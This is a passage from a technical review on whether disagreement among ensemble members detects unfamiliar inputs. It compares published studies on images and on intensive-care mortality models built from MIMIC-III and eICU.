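A range check won't flag a patient whose values are each ordinary but occur together in no training patient, such as a 25-year-old with the kidney function typical of an 85-year-old. Such a patient lies between groups of training patients rather than beyond them. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* that ensembles are least reliable for these patients, and that unfamiliar combinations may matter more in medicine than extreme values.

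Lindenmeyer and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy data set that has one input and one output. Small clusters of points lie at whole numbers along the horizontal axis, and their heights alternate between about 1 and −1. A network trained on all the clusters learns to zigzag between them. When the researchers removed randomly chosen clusters during training, the network's curve became straight lines between the remaining clusters.

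If every member's logit follows a straight line between two groups of training patients, the members have little room to disagree about patients who fall between the groups, because two straight lines are never further apart there than they are at one of the ends. Suppose one member gives logits of −2.1 for the first group and 1.1 for the second, while another gives −1.9 and 0.9. They differ by 0.2 at each group, but halfway between the groups both give −0.5, so their disagreement is zero. If the lines continue past the second group by the distance between the groups, they reach 4.3 and 3.7, and the gap is three times as wide as it was at either group.

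Lindenmeyer and colleagues use this argument to explain the weak results of an ensemble of 33 transformers on intensive-care records. The toy experiment is at best suggestive evidence for it, because it shows fitted curves for a problem with one input and does not measure the spread of an ensemble. The researchers also blame particular training choices, including ReLU units, the Adam training algorithm and penalties on large weights, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

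D'Angelo and Fortuin provide better evidence, also in one dimension. They trained several kinds of ensemble on two clusters of points with a gap between them. The predictions of a plain deep ensemble stayed too close together in the gap. The reference samples, drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but nearly exact way to sample from the posterior, spread widely there. So in this example the ensemble approximated the posterior poorly in the gap, where a warning would have been useful.

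### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Members also disagree less when each is itself an ensemble, as in the starting example of *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024). Each member's prediction is then an average over several networks, and averages vary less than single predictions. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages of four networks have one of 0.05, and averages of 12 have one of about 0.03. With very large groups, the disagreement would vanish.

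Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers fell, and so did the detection AUROC. Kirsch notes that the drop in AUROC, though it looks modest, is as large as the usual gap between the best methods and simple baselines.

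Developers have no reason to build an ensemble of ensembles, but Kirsch hypothesises that an ordinary ensemble of wide networks is already one. Each layer of a wide network averages over many units, which would make the network itself work like an ensemble. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Their accuracy stayed about the same while their mutual information shrank, both on digits and on unfamiliar images such as photographs of clothing.

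In a further experiment, Kirsch took one wide digit classifier and searched for ten subsets of its weights that each worked as a classifier but overlapped as little as possible. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. The hidden-ensemble hypothesis predicts this, though Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible. The hypothesis also fits a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights, but Kirsch calls this link speculative.

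Less disagreement does not always mean worse detection. Halving every score, for instance, would leave the AUROC unchanged. When Kirsch widened the digit classifiers, the AUROC for detecting photographs of clothing rose slightly. Fellaji and Pennerath, who had described the shrinkage earlier in 2024, found the same for digits but much worse detection for wider networks trained on CIFAR-10. The shrinkage seems to be general, but its effect on detection varies with the data.

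The problem may be mild for hospital records, because the networks used on them, such as the 30-unit one for MIMIC-III, are small. It is a greater concern for large image models. A hospital that moves to a bigger model of any kind will need to reset its detection threshold.

### Forcing the members apart

If members drift towards the same solution, developers can push them apart during training. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, describes such "repulsive" ensembles as a remedy for underestimated uncertainty and lists uses in particle physics and cosmology. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's version, every training step moves a member towards a lower loss and also away from members that resemble it. They measure the resemblance of members i and j with

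k(fᵢ, fⱼ) = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖² / h)

where fᵢ stands for member i's outputs on a batch of training examples and h sets how far the repulsion reaches. The value is 1 for identical members and close to 0 for very different ones. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that, with suitable scaling, a repulsive ensemble approaches the Bayesian posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

Applying the repulsion to the weights worked less well. Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for example if they differ only in the order of their hidden units. In the example with two clusters, only the methods that compared outputs produced wide uncertainty in the gap. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists two other places where researchers have applied repulsion: the network's internal features and the gradients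 of its output with respect to the input.

The results on real images are mixed. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained classifiers on photographs of clothing and used handwritten digits as OOD inputs. Repelling the members' outputs from each other raised the detection AUROC of the disagreement score from 0.975 to 0.980. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as OOD inputs, repulsion raised the AUROC of disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758 but lowered that of predictive entropy from 0.843 to 0.791. The plain ensemble's entropy was the best detector in that test.

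Repulsion also requires choosing inputs on which to compare the members. D'Angelo and Fortuin use training examples, so repulsion acts directly only where the data already constrain the members. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive variant that freezes a pretrained network, adds several output layers and repels them from one another on a chosen set of "repulsion samples". To get disagreement on unfamiliar patients, a hospital would ideally choose samples that resemble them, which means guessing in advance what those patients will look like.

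An ensemble of output layers that share one frozen network takes little compute, because each patient needs only one pass through the network, but the layers easily converge to nearly the same function. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that grows when the internal outputs of different members rise and fall together across the training images. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier with ten members, the average variance of the predictions was 0.0093 with this penalty, 0.00005 with an older method that forces the members' weights to point in different directions, and 0.0221 with ten fully separate networks.

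The extra spread did not improve detection on that classifier, which was only 81% accurate. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.68 with the older remedy and 0.61 with the new penalty. The ten separate networks had about 400 times the variance of the older remedy but reached only 0.67. The penalty did help on a stronger network with 94% accuracy, raising the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858 for near-OOD images and from 0.892 to 0.912 for far-OOD images, although a method that measures distance to the nearest training examples did better on both. When Gillis and colleagues made the penalty eight times stronger, the members became even more diverse, but the AUROC fell to 0.765 for near-OOD images and 0.833 for far-OOD images. To detect OOD inputs, members have to differ more on them than on familiar ones, and a penalty that increases their differences everywhere does not ensure this.

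### Would exact Bayesian inference flag unfamiliar patients?

Researchers who try to bring ensembles closer to the posterior assume that the posterior itself would signal OOD inputs. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) question this assumption in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, and D'Angelo and Henning (2021) extend the argument against it in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

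In their simplest argument, only two models are possible, and the two give different predictions for every input. Once enough data have shown which one is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs far from the data. Bayesian inference removes uncertainty about which model is correct, so whether any uncertainty remains about unfamiliar inputs depends on how many different models the prior allowed.

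To study real network designs without approximation, D'Angelo and Henning use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior has an exact formula. Its uncertainty about an input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, the βᵢ are weights that depend on the data, and the kernel k(x, x′) describes how closely the outputs for two inputs are tied together. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k depends only on the distance between the inputs. The first term is then constant, and the sum is large only near training data, so uncertainty is high everywhere else. This is exactly how an OOD detector should behave.

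The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties. Its first term varies from input to input, and k does not act like a measure of distance. In a two-dimensional example, the ReLU network's uncertainty followed the training data much less closely than the RBF kernel's, and HMC samples from networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns. In a test with handwritten digits, one familiar digit had a higher uncertainty than a photograph of clothing. Most of this evidence comes from problems with one or two input variables, and for the digits D'Angelo and Henning used only 1,000 training images per task. These results refute the idea that exact inference always detects OOD inputs, but they do not show how often it would fail on patients with hundreds of measurements.

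In the two-dimensional example, networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel. So did networks whose units respond only to inputs near a centre point, although their uncertainty fell again far from the data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) takes a related approach by making the output layer sensitive to distance.

A model that is more uncertain away from its training data can be less accurate. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating wave once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that assumes the pattern repeats. The repeating kernel had about half the error on test data, 0.014 against 0.029, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. Similarly, if developers of a mortality model build in the rule that risk never falls as lactate rises, the ensemble members will tend to agree about patients whose lactate is higher than any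 in the training data, and they may well be right. Without the rule, the members are freer to disagree about these patients, but their predictions may be worse.

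## Does ensemble disagreement beat a single model's confidence?

A hospital that runs one network can already use that network's confidence in its predictions as a warning score. Training several more networks is worthwhile only if the ensemble gives a better warning.

### The single-model baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated a low value of a network's highest class probability as a sign that the input is OOD or the prediction is wrong. This measure of a single model's confidence is called maximum softmax probability, after the softmax function, which turns logits into class probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as "nontrivial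 to surpass".

The score worked well on many tasks. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with a detection AUROC of 0.95. A classifier of handwritten digits separated digits from printed letters with an AUROC of 0.85. A model that labels parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles reached 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper writing than tweets are.

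These results depend on how the scores rank inputs, because the probabilities themselves are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The detection AUROC was still 0.90 because most real digits got even higher confidence.

### With two classes, confidence measures closeness to 50%

A mortality model has only two classes. If it predicts a risk of death p, its confidence is

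max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + |p − ½|

so the least confident predictions are those closest to 50%. Entropy is also highest at 50% and falls steadily on either side, which means that confidence and entropy rank patients identically and always have the same detection AUROC. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, point out the same equivalence. It breaks down with three or more classes. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same maximum as 50%, 25% and 25%, but their entropy is 0.69 rather than 1.04.

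The predictive entropy of an ensemble has the same property, because it depends only on the average prediction. Averaging can change a patient's estimated risk, but the entropy still measures how close that risk is to 50%.

A predicted probability near 50% can be a good warning that an input is unfamiliar when familiar inputs rarely get one. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested it on reviews of other products. Its average confidence on the product reviews was only 62%, and confidence separated them from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. Most film reviews express a clear opinion, so a probability near 50% was unusual for them.

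In a ward where few patients die, most predicted risks of death lie below 50%, and among those, the risk closest to 50% is the highest one. Suppose four ID patients have predicted risks of 1%, 4%, 10% and 30%, and two OOD patients have risks of 2% and 6%. The OOD patient has the higher risk in three of the eight ID-OOD pairs, so the detection AUROC is 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The first patient flagged would be the ID patient with a risk of 30%.

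If the out-of-distribution patients were sicker than the in-distribution patients, a mortality model's confidence could detect them with a high AUROC just because the model gave them higher risks. The AUROC therefore reflects how sick the two groups look as much as how unfamiliar one of them is.

### The experiments that made ensembles the favourite

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The predictive entropy for the letters rose much faster as they added ensemble members than as they added passes of Monte Carlo dropout. With dropout, some letters still had near-zero entropy, meaning the network assigned almost all the probability to one digit. They found a similar pattern when they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. In a third test, they trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other categories,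 and uncertainty about the unknown categories improved as the ensemble grew. On the full ImageNet task, the average cross-entropy loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, then compared ensembles of ten models with several other methods on images, text and advertising data, under mild to severe shifts. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The advertising data set, Criteo, contains 37 million online advertisements, and the model predicts whether a user will click. It resembles hospital records more than photographs do, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features and a yes-or-no outcome that is positive about a quarter of the time. To simulate a shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories at random, a cruder version of what happened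 when the MIMIC hospital changed its codes.

The table shows the median result across the shifted versions of each data set, and lower values are better throughout. The Brier score is the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Temperature scaling divides a single network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out in-distribution data.

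| Data set and measure | Single network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Criteo, Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
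| Criteo, calibration error | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score on all three data sets, but on Criteo it was no better calibrated than a single network. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble on Criteo once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

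In another test, networks learned to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and then received sequences from 60 new classes. The ensemble did best, but it was still right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

Both groups judged unfamiliar inputs by the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction, and neither tested the spread of predictions across ensemble members as an OOD detector. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues looked at examples of disagreement and found that their digit classifiers agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

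### Three claims

Researchers often cite these experiments as evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs, but this merges three claims:

- Averaging the members' predictions improves accuracy.
- Averaging improves the confidence score, so that it separates ID from OOD inputs better.
- The spread across members carries information that the average lacks.

Only the last claim would justify using the ensemble standard deviation instead of the ensemble's average risk.

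The claim about accuracy has the firmest support because part of it is a mathematical fact. For any input, the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction equals the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. Patient C from the earlier example had predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If C dies, the members' average Brier score is 0.66, and the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.50. The difference of 0.16 is C's variance of 0.08 added once for each of the two classes, and it is the same if C survives. The averaged prediction therefore can't have a worse Brier score than the members do on average, though a single larger network might still beat both.

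### Averaging a confidence score

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compared the average of ensemble members' outputs with the spread among them. Xia and Bouganis trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 ImageNet classes. The ensemble misclassified 16.3% of the test images, against 19.0% for the average member. They then tried to detect images from nine other sets, including plants, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

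Besides confidence and entropy, they used a score called energy:

energy = −ln Σ exp(v_k)

where v_k is the logit for class k. Energy is high when no class has a large logit. The table gives the mean detection AUROC over the nine sets.

| Score | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Average of the members' entropies | – | 0.881 |
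| Energy, averaged over members | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.835 |

Averaging over the ensemble improved every score by about 0.02, but mutual information, the measure of disagreement, did worse than one network's confidence. On the plant images, mutual information reached 0.820 and a single network's entropy reached 0.896. The best ensemble score was the average of the members' energies, and energy from one network beat the entropy of five. Differences were smaller on the near-OOD set, made of ImageNet classes similar to the 200 in training, where mutual information reached 0.779, one network's entropy 0.782 and the ensemble's entropy 0.797. Energy did worse than entropy on this set.

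Xia and Bouganis attribute the gain from averaging to the five networks making mistakes on different images. Each network's score is already an imperfect detector, and averaging the scores cancels some of the mistakes, just as averaging predictions improves classification. This explanation does not treat disagreement as a sign of novelty.

They also explain why mutual information did badly. It equals predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy, so it can be large only when members are individually confident in different answers. With two classes, predictive entropy can't exceed 0.693. If the members' average entropy is 0.6, mutual information can be at most 0.093. Most unfamiliar images made every member unsure, which limited how much the members could disagree. Mutual information subtracts that uncertainty, which was most of the signal that the images were unfamiliar.

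The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images that were chosen because a similar network had classified them confidently. Ensemble members also tended to be confident about these images, but in different classes, and mutual information was the best score. This selection puts confidence scores at a disadvantage, so the result shows that disagreement can catch cases that confidence misses, but not how often that would happen in a hospital.

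The energy score would not transfer directly to a mortality model with a single logit z. Treating survival as a second class with a logit of zero gives an energy of −ln(1 + exp(z)), which falls as the predicted risk rises. The score would therefore flag the patients with the lowest predicted risks, whether or not they resembled the training data.

### Spread after controlling for the members' uncertainty

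Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied whether spread adds anything to the uncertainty that single networks already express. They measured a network's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which for two classes equals 2p(1 − p). With this measure,

uncertainty of the average prediction = variance across members + average uncertainty of the members

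Patient C's total uncertainty of 0.50 is the sum of 0.16 from disagreement between the models and 0.34 from the average uncertainty of the individual models. For patient B, whose five predictions lay between 0.48 and 0.52, disagreement contributes 0.0004 of the 0.50, and the individual models' uncertainty contributes the other 0.4996.

If variance among ensemble members detects unfamiliar inputs, it should be larger for OOD inputs than for ID inputs even when the members are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with plain deep ensembles of five networks, using ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Their OOD images showed the same classes as the training images but came from new collections or had artificial corruptions.

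The variance was higher on the OOD images overall, as earlier experiments had found. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, ID and OOD images had almost the same variance. The differences were a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant. The overall variance was higher because the individual members were uncertain about a larger share of the OOD images.

This result limits what any detector could gain from the spread. Let u be the members' average uncertainty and v their variance. The best possible detector flags inputs for which the ratio p_OOD(u, v) / p_ID(u, v) is high. Each probability splits into two factors, so the ratio equals

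[p_OOD(u) / p_ID(u)] × [p_OOD(v | u) / p_ID(v | u)]

If the variance v has the same distribution in both groups once u is known, the second factor is 1, and measuring v can't improve detection. Abe and colleagues found that the distributions match closely but not exactly, so measuring v could still improve detection slightly.

Abe and colleagues checked that their test could detect extra disagreement by applying it to a Gaussian process, for which exact Bayesian uncertainty is available. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. The variance was much higher outside the training range, even at the same level of noise in the outcomes. The failure was therefore specific to the neural ensembles, and Abe and colleagues caution against treating their members as true samples from the posterior.

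### One larger network instead of several small ones

Abe and colleagues next compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new version, about what the researchers would expect from two ensembles of equal performance.

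The variance among the ensemble members' predictions equals the expected improvement in Brier score from averaging them, so Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement mainly shows where a better network would predict more accurately. Those cases may well include unfamiliar patients, but they also include familiar patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles hold up better under distribution shift. A single network's performance on shifted images is largely predictable from its performance on familiar ones, so single networks fall along a line when the two are plotted against each other. An ensemble that resisted shifts better than its performance on familiar images predicts would lie off that line. Compared with 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy, loss, Brier score and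 a measure of calibration. For accuracy, the coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks differed by at most 1%. Combining different network designs did not change the result.

Simply enlarging a single network may not give a developer the same benefit as an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shifts. Abe and colleagues compared models that already performed equally well, and they acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance.

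Their study covers large networks that can fit their training images almost perfectly, and they don't expect every result to hold for other models, such as ensembles of decision trees. The small networks typically used on hospital records may also behave differently. Their main tests didn't include new classes. Xia and Bouganis did test new classes and found a similar pattern. At a given average entropy, mutual information was about the same for ID and OOD images in most of the sets they plotted, and slightly higher for textures.

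### The defenders' replies

Some researchers accept that disagreement within plain ensembles is uninformative and try to train better members. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* that networks trained from different starting weights learn internal features that are too similar. They gave each member a different training task on the same data, and the resulting ensemble detected OOD images better than a plain deep ensemble or a single network of comparable size. This result supports using more varied members, but the gain could come from a better average rather than more informative disagreement.

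*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) gives more direct evidence about spread. Its ensembles are several output layers on one shared network that classifies satellite images. After normal training, the layers' confidence detected OOD images reasonably well, but their predictions were highly correlated. For one of the two network designs, training the layers to agree on familiar images and disagree elsewhere raised the AUROC of mutual information, a measure of their disagreement, by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points on four OOD sets. In that design, mutual information also detected OOD images better than it did in an ensemble of five separate networks. An earlier version of this training needed a separate collection of OOD examples, which *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) makes unnecessary.

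Another reply is that disagreement measures something other than unfamiliarity. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that mutual information and variance, two measures of disagreement, estimate regret, which is how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one. The best score for OOD detection is how much more common an input is in the OOD population than in the training population, which doesn't depend on the prediction task. A patient from another hospital whose risk the model still predicts well should have a high OOD score and low regret.

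Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 uncertainty methods on images labelled by several people, using the spread of human answers to approximate the true probabilities. Some methods ranked near the top for regret and near the bottom for another task, or the reverse. A poor detection AUROC therefore doesn't prove that ensemble disagreement is useless, but a hospital can't cite success on regret as evidence that it will find OOD patients.

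### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the question. *Position* (2026) is among the studies whose results support the critics. It plots ensemble uncertainty for familiar images and for photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the familiar images.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles. They gave the best OOD detection among the methods compared for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. Epistemic uncertainty tends to shrink as models get larger, but it shrank less in ensembles than in the other methods. The comparison left out detectors based on logits, such as energy, which had beaten ensemble entropy in Xia and Bouganis's test.

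Two other papers compare ensembles with new one-network methods. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), the methods return a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. The best ensemble of five beat the one-network method on all five OOD image sets, by 0.03 to 0.06 in AUROC, and increasing it to ten members added about 0.01 more. Another five-member method did worse than the one-network method, so the number of members alone does not decide the result. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), a one-network method beat ensembles of ten on accuracy, confidence estimation and one OOD set when the task was to distinguish closely related classes, such as bird species.

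Better OOD detection can also come with worse predictions on familiar inputs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. With 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles detected OOD inputs better but made worse predictions on familiar ones. The best method varied with the data set and the network.

### Pretrained and foundation models

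Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on general data, to their task. Training several such models from scratch is usually too expensive, so ensemble members share most of their weights. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. They froze the directions and let each member learn its own strengths, small offsets and output layer, which added less than 1% to the number of weights. On image and language models with 22 million to 7 billion weights, the method improved calibration over a single model and performed about as well as an ensemble of separate models.

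*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tests a simpler version on film reviews, with three classifiers on top of one shared copy of the language model BERT. This ensemble performed best overall on accuracy, calibration and OOD detection, while Monte Carlo dropout improved only OOD detection. Both studies support averaging for pretrained models, but an overall advantage like this does not show whether the members' disagreement contributed to it.

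Most of this evidence comes from image classification with ten or more classes, where an uncertain network can divide its probability among many of them. A mortality model's confidence is low only when its predicted risk is near 50%, so an unfamiliar patient with a predicted risk of 2% looks like a confident case. Five such models could still give that patient risks ranging from 0.1% to 8%, a disagreement that no single prediction could reveal. Hospital data are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to matter, and the next section covers a 2026 comparison of confidence and spread on MIMIC-III.

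## Does it find unfamiliar patients in intensive-care records?

Two 2020 studies from the Amsterdam company Pacmed, which share two authors, tested ensembles on the same 21,139 intensive-care stays and reached partly different conclusions. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, found that ensembles missed most groups of unfamiliar patients but were less certain about the groups whose deaths they predicted badly. Later that year, Ulmer and colleagues tested more models and found a group that the models predicted badly but did not flag.

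### The patients and the models

Both studies use the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers started with the 61,532 stays in MIMIC-III and kept those of adults who stayed at least 48 hours. They excluded stays with no data from that period and admissions with several ICU transfers. The death rate in the remaining stays was 13.2%. Ulmer and colleagues applied the same rules to eICU and got another 38,072 stays, with a death rate of 12.5%.

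Ulmer and colleagues used 14 measurements that both databases record, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood pH. They took seven overlapping stretches of each patient's series of readings: the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. For each stretch they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of readings, giving 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. Because the features include the number of readings, a hospital that measures blood pressure twice as often would produce different inputs even if its patients were identical.

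The tests covered plain, bootstrapped and anchored ensembles, a single network with and without recalibrated probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout, logistic regression, and Bayes-by-Backprop, a Bayesian network that learns a bell curve for each weight. Methods that give several predictions per patient used standard deviation, predictive entropy and mutual information as warning scores, while single models used confidence and entropy. On MIMIC-III, the models predicted death with AUROCs of 0.835 to 0.849, except for Bayes-by-Backprop at 0.628, so the detection results below mostly come from models that predict death reasonably well.

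### Multiplying one value by up to 10,000

The first test imitated corrupted data. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by the same factor (10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000) for every test patient, then checked how well the warning scores separated the corrupted records from the originals. They repeated this with 100 different features for each factor and averaged the detection AUROCs.

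For most models, the AUROC fell to well below 0.5 as the values became more absurd, whereas a good detector's would have risen. This happened on both databases and with every warning score the researchers used.

A made-up ensemble of three models shows why detection does worse than guessing. Suppose one feature of a patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the models give it weights of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The rest of the record adds −2 to each model's logit.

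| Feature multiplied by | Members' predicted risks | Ensemble standard deviation | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1%, 15.4%, 15.8% | 0.003 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 66.8%, 73.1%, 78.6% | 0.048 | 0.58 |
| 100 | all above 99.99% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the value by 10 raises both scores, as it should. Multiplying it by 100 makes all three members predict death with certainty, so the scores drop below their original values and the corrupted record ranks as more familiar than the correct one. The scores then stay there however large the value becomes, which follows from the theorem on ReLU networks.

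Some of the 100 features must have mattered little to the networks, and multiplying those would leave the AUROC near 0.5. An average well below 0.5 therefore means that the AUROC for some other features was even lower than the average.

Meijerink and colleagues had run a similar test with 30 random features and factors of 10 and 1,000. Their ensembles also became more certain on average. Neither more flexible networks nor a smaller training set removed the confident areas far from the data. They point out that this behaviour can be reasonable. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, a very high predicted risk is sensible at 100 °C, even though no patient has that temperature. This reasoning applies when a patient's true value is extreme, but not when a nurse mistypes a stable patient's value.

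Both groups note that their results conflict with those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose ensembles performed best on advertising data with randomly replaced categories. A replaced category still appears in the training data, whereas multiplying a value can move it any distance from that data. Ovadia and colleagues also measured how good the predictions remained, and Ulmer and colleagues argue that a model can predict well on shifted data without being able to detect the shift.

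### The anchored ensemble

Two neural methods, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop, avoided the collapse. Ulmer and colleagues guess that the anchored ensemble did so because its anchors push the members towards different solutions, so their confident regions overlap less.

This could work because anchoring leaves each member with different values for the weights that hardly matter for ordinary patients. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.02 in one member and −0.03 in another. When the feature's value is 1.5, these weights change the logits by less than 0.05. When it is 15,000, the first member predicts a probability of death near 1 and the second near 0, so the ensemble standard deviation is large.

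The evidence for this explanation is thin. Ulmer and colleagues plotted the predictive entropy of a plain and an anchored ensemble on a toy data set, and the anchored one had larger areas of high uncertainty. On the patient records, the bootstrapped ensemble still collapsed even though each member trained on a different sample of patients, so making the members differ is not always enough. Ulmer and colleagues attribute the success of Bayes-by-Backprop to underfitting, since its mortality predictions were poor. They see the anchored ensemble's slightly worse mortality predictions as a trade-off for keeping its members different.

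### Leaving out a group of patients

For the second test, Ulmer and colleagues removed one patient group at a time from the training data, trained the models on everyone else, and compared that group's scores with those of ordinary test patients. Medical professionals helped choose the groups, which were meant to resemble real changes in a hospital, such as a different mix of admissions or a new disease.

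The table lists seven of the groups from MIMIC-III. The second column gives the share of the 588 features whose average differed significantly between that group and the other patients. The death rates come from Meijerink and colleagues, who used the same adult stays. The last column gives the plain ensemble's task AUROC on that group, which was excluded from its training.

| Group left out | Features that differed | Died in hospital | Task AUROC on the group |
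|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | – | 0.36 |
| Planned admissions | 64% | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 59% | 14.8% | 0.74 |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 57% | 21.7% | 0.78 |
| Black patients | 51% | 9.2% | 0.85 |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | 13.5% | 0.81 |
| Men | 30% | 13.0% | 0.85 |

The models detected the newborns and failed on all the other groups. Planned admissions were among the worst failures.

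A high share of differing features mostly reflects the size of the groups. This selection of MIMIC-III has 2,840 planned and 18,299 emergency stays, enough for a difference in averages of about one-twentieth of a standard deviation to be significant (p < 0.01). A detector using only such a feature would have an AUROC of about 0.51. In eICU, planned admissions differed from the rest in 81% of the features, a larger share than for the newborns, but they lay scattered among the other patients when Ulmer and colleagues plotted everyone in two dimensions.

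Many small differences could still add up, but a network trained to predict mortality isn't trained to add them up. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the models learn to rely on some features more than others. If two groups differ mainly in features that barely help predict death, the difference has little effect on the output, so neither the average prediction nor the spread can reveal it.

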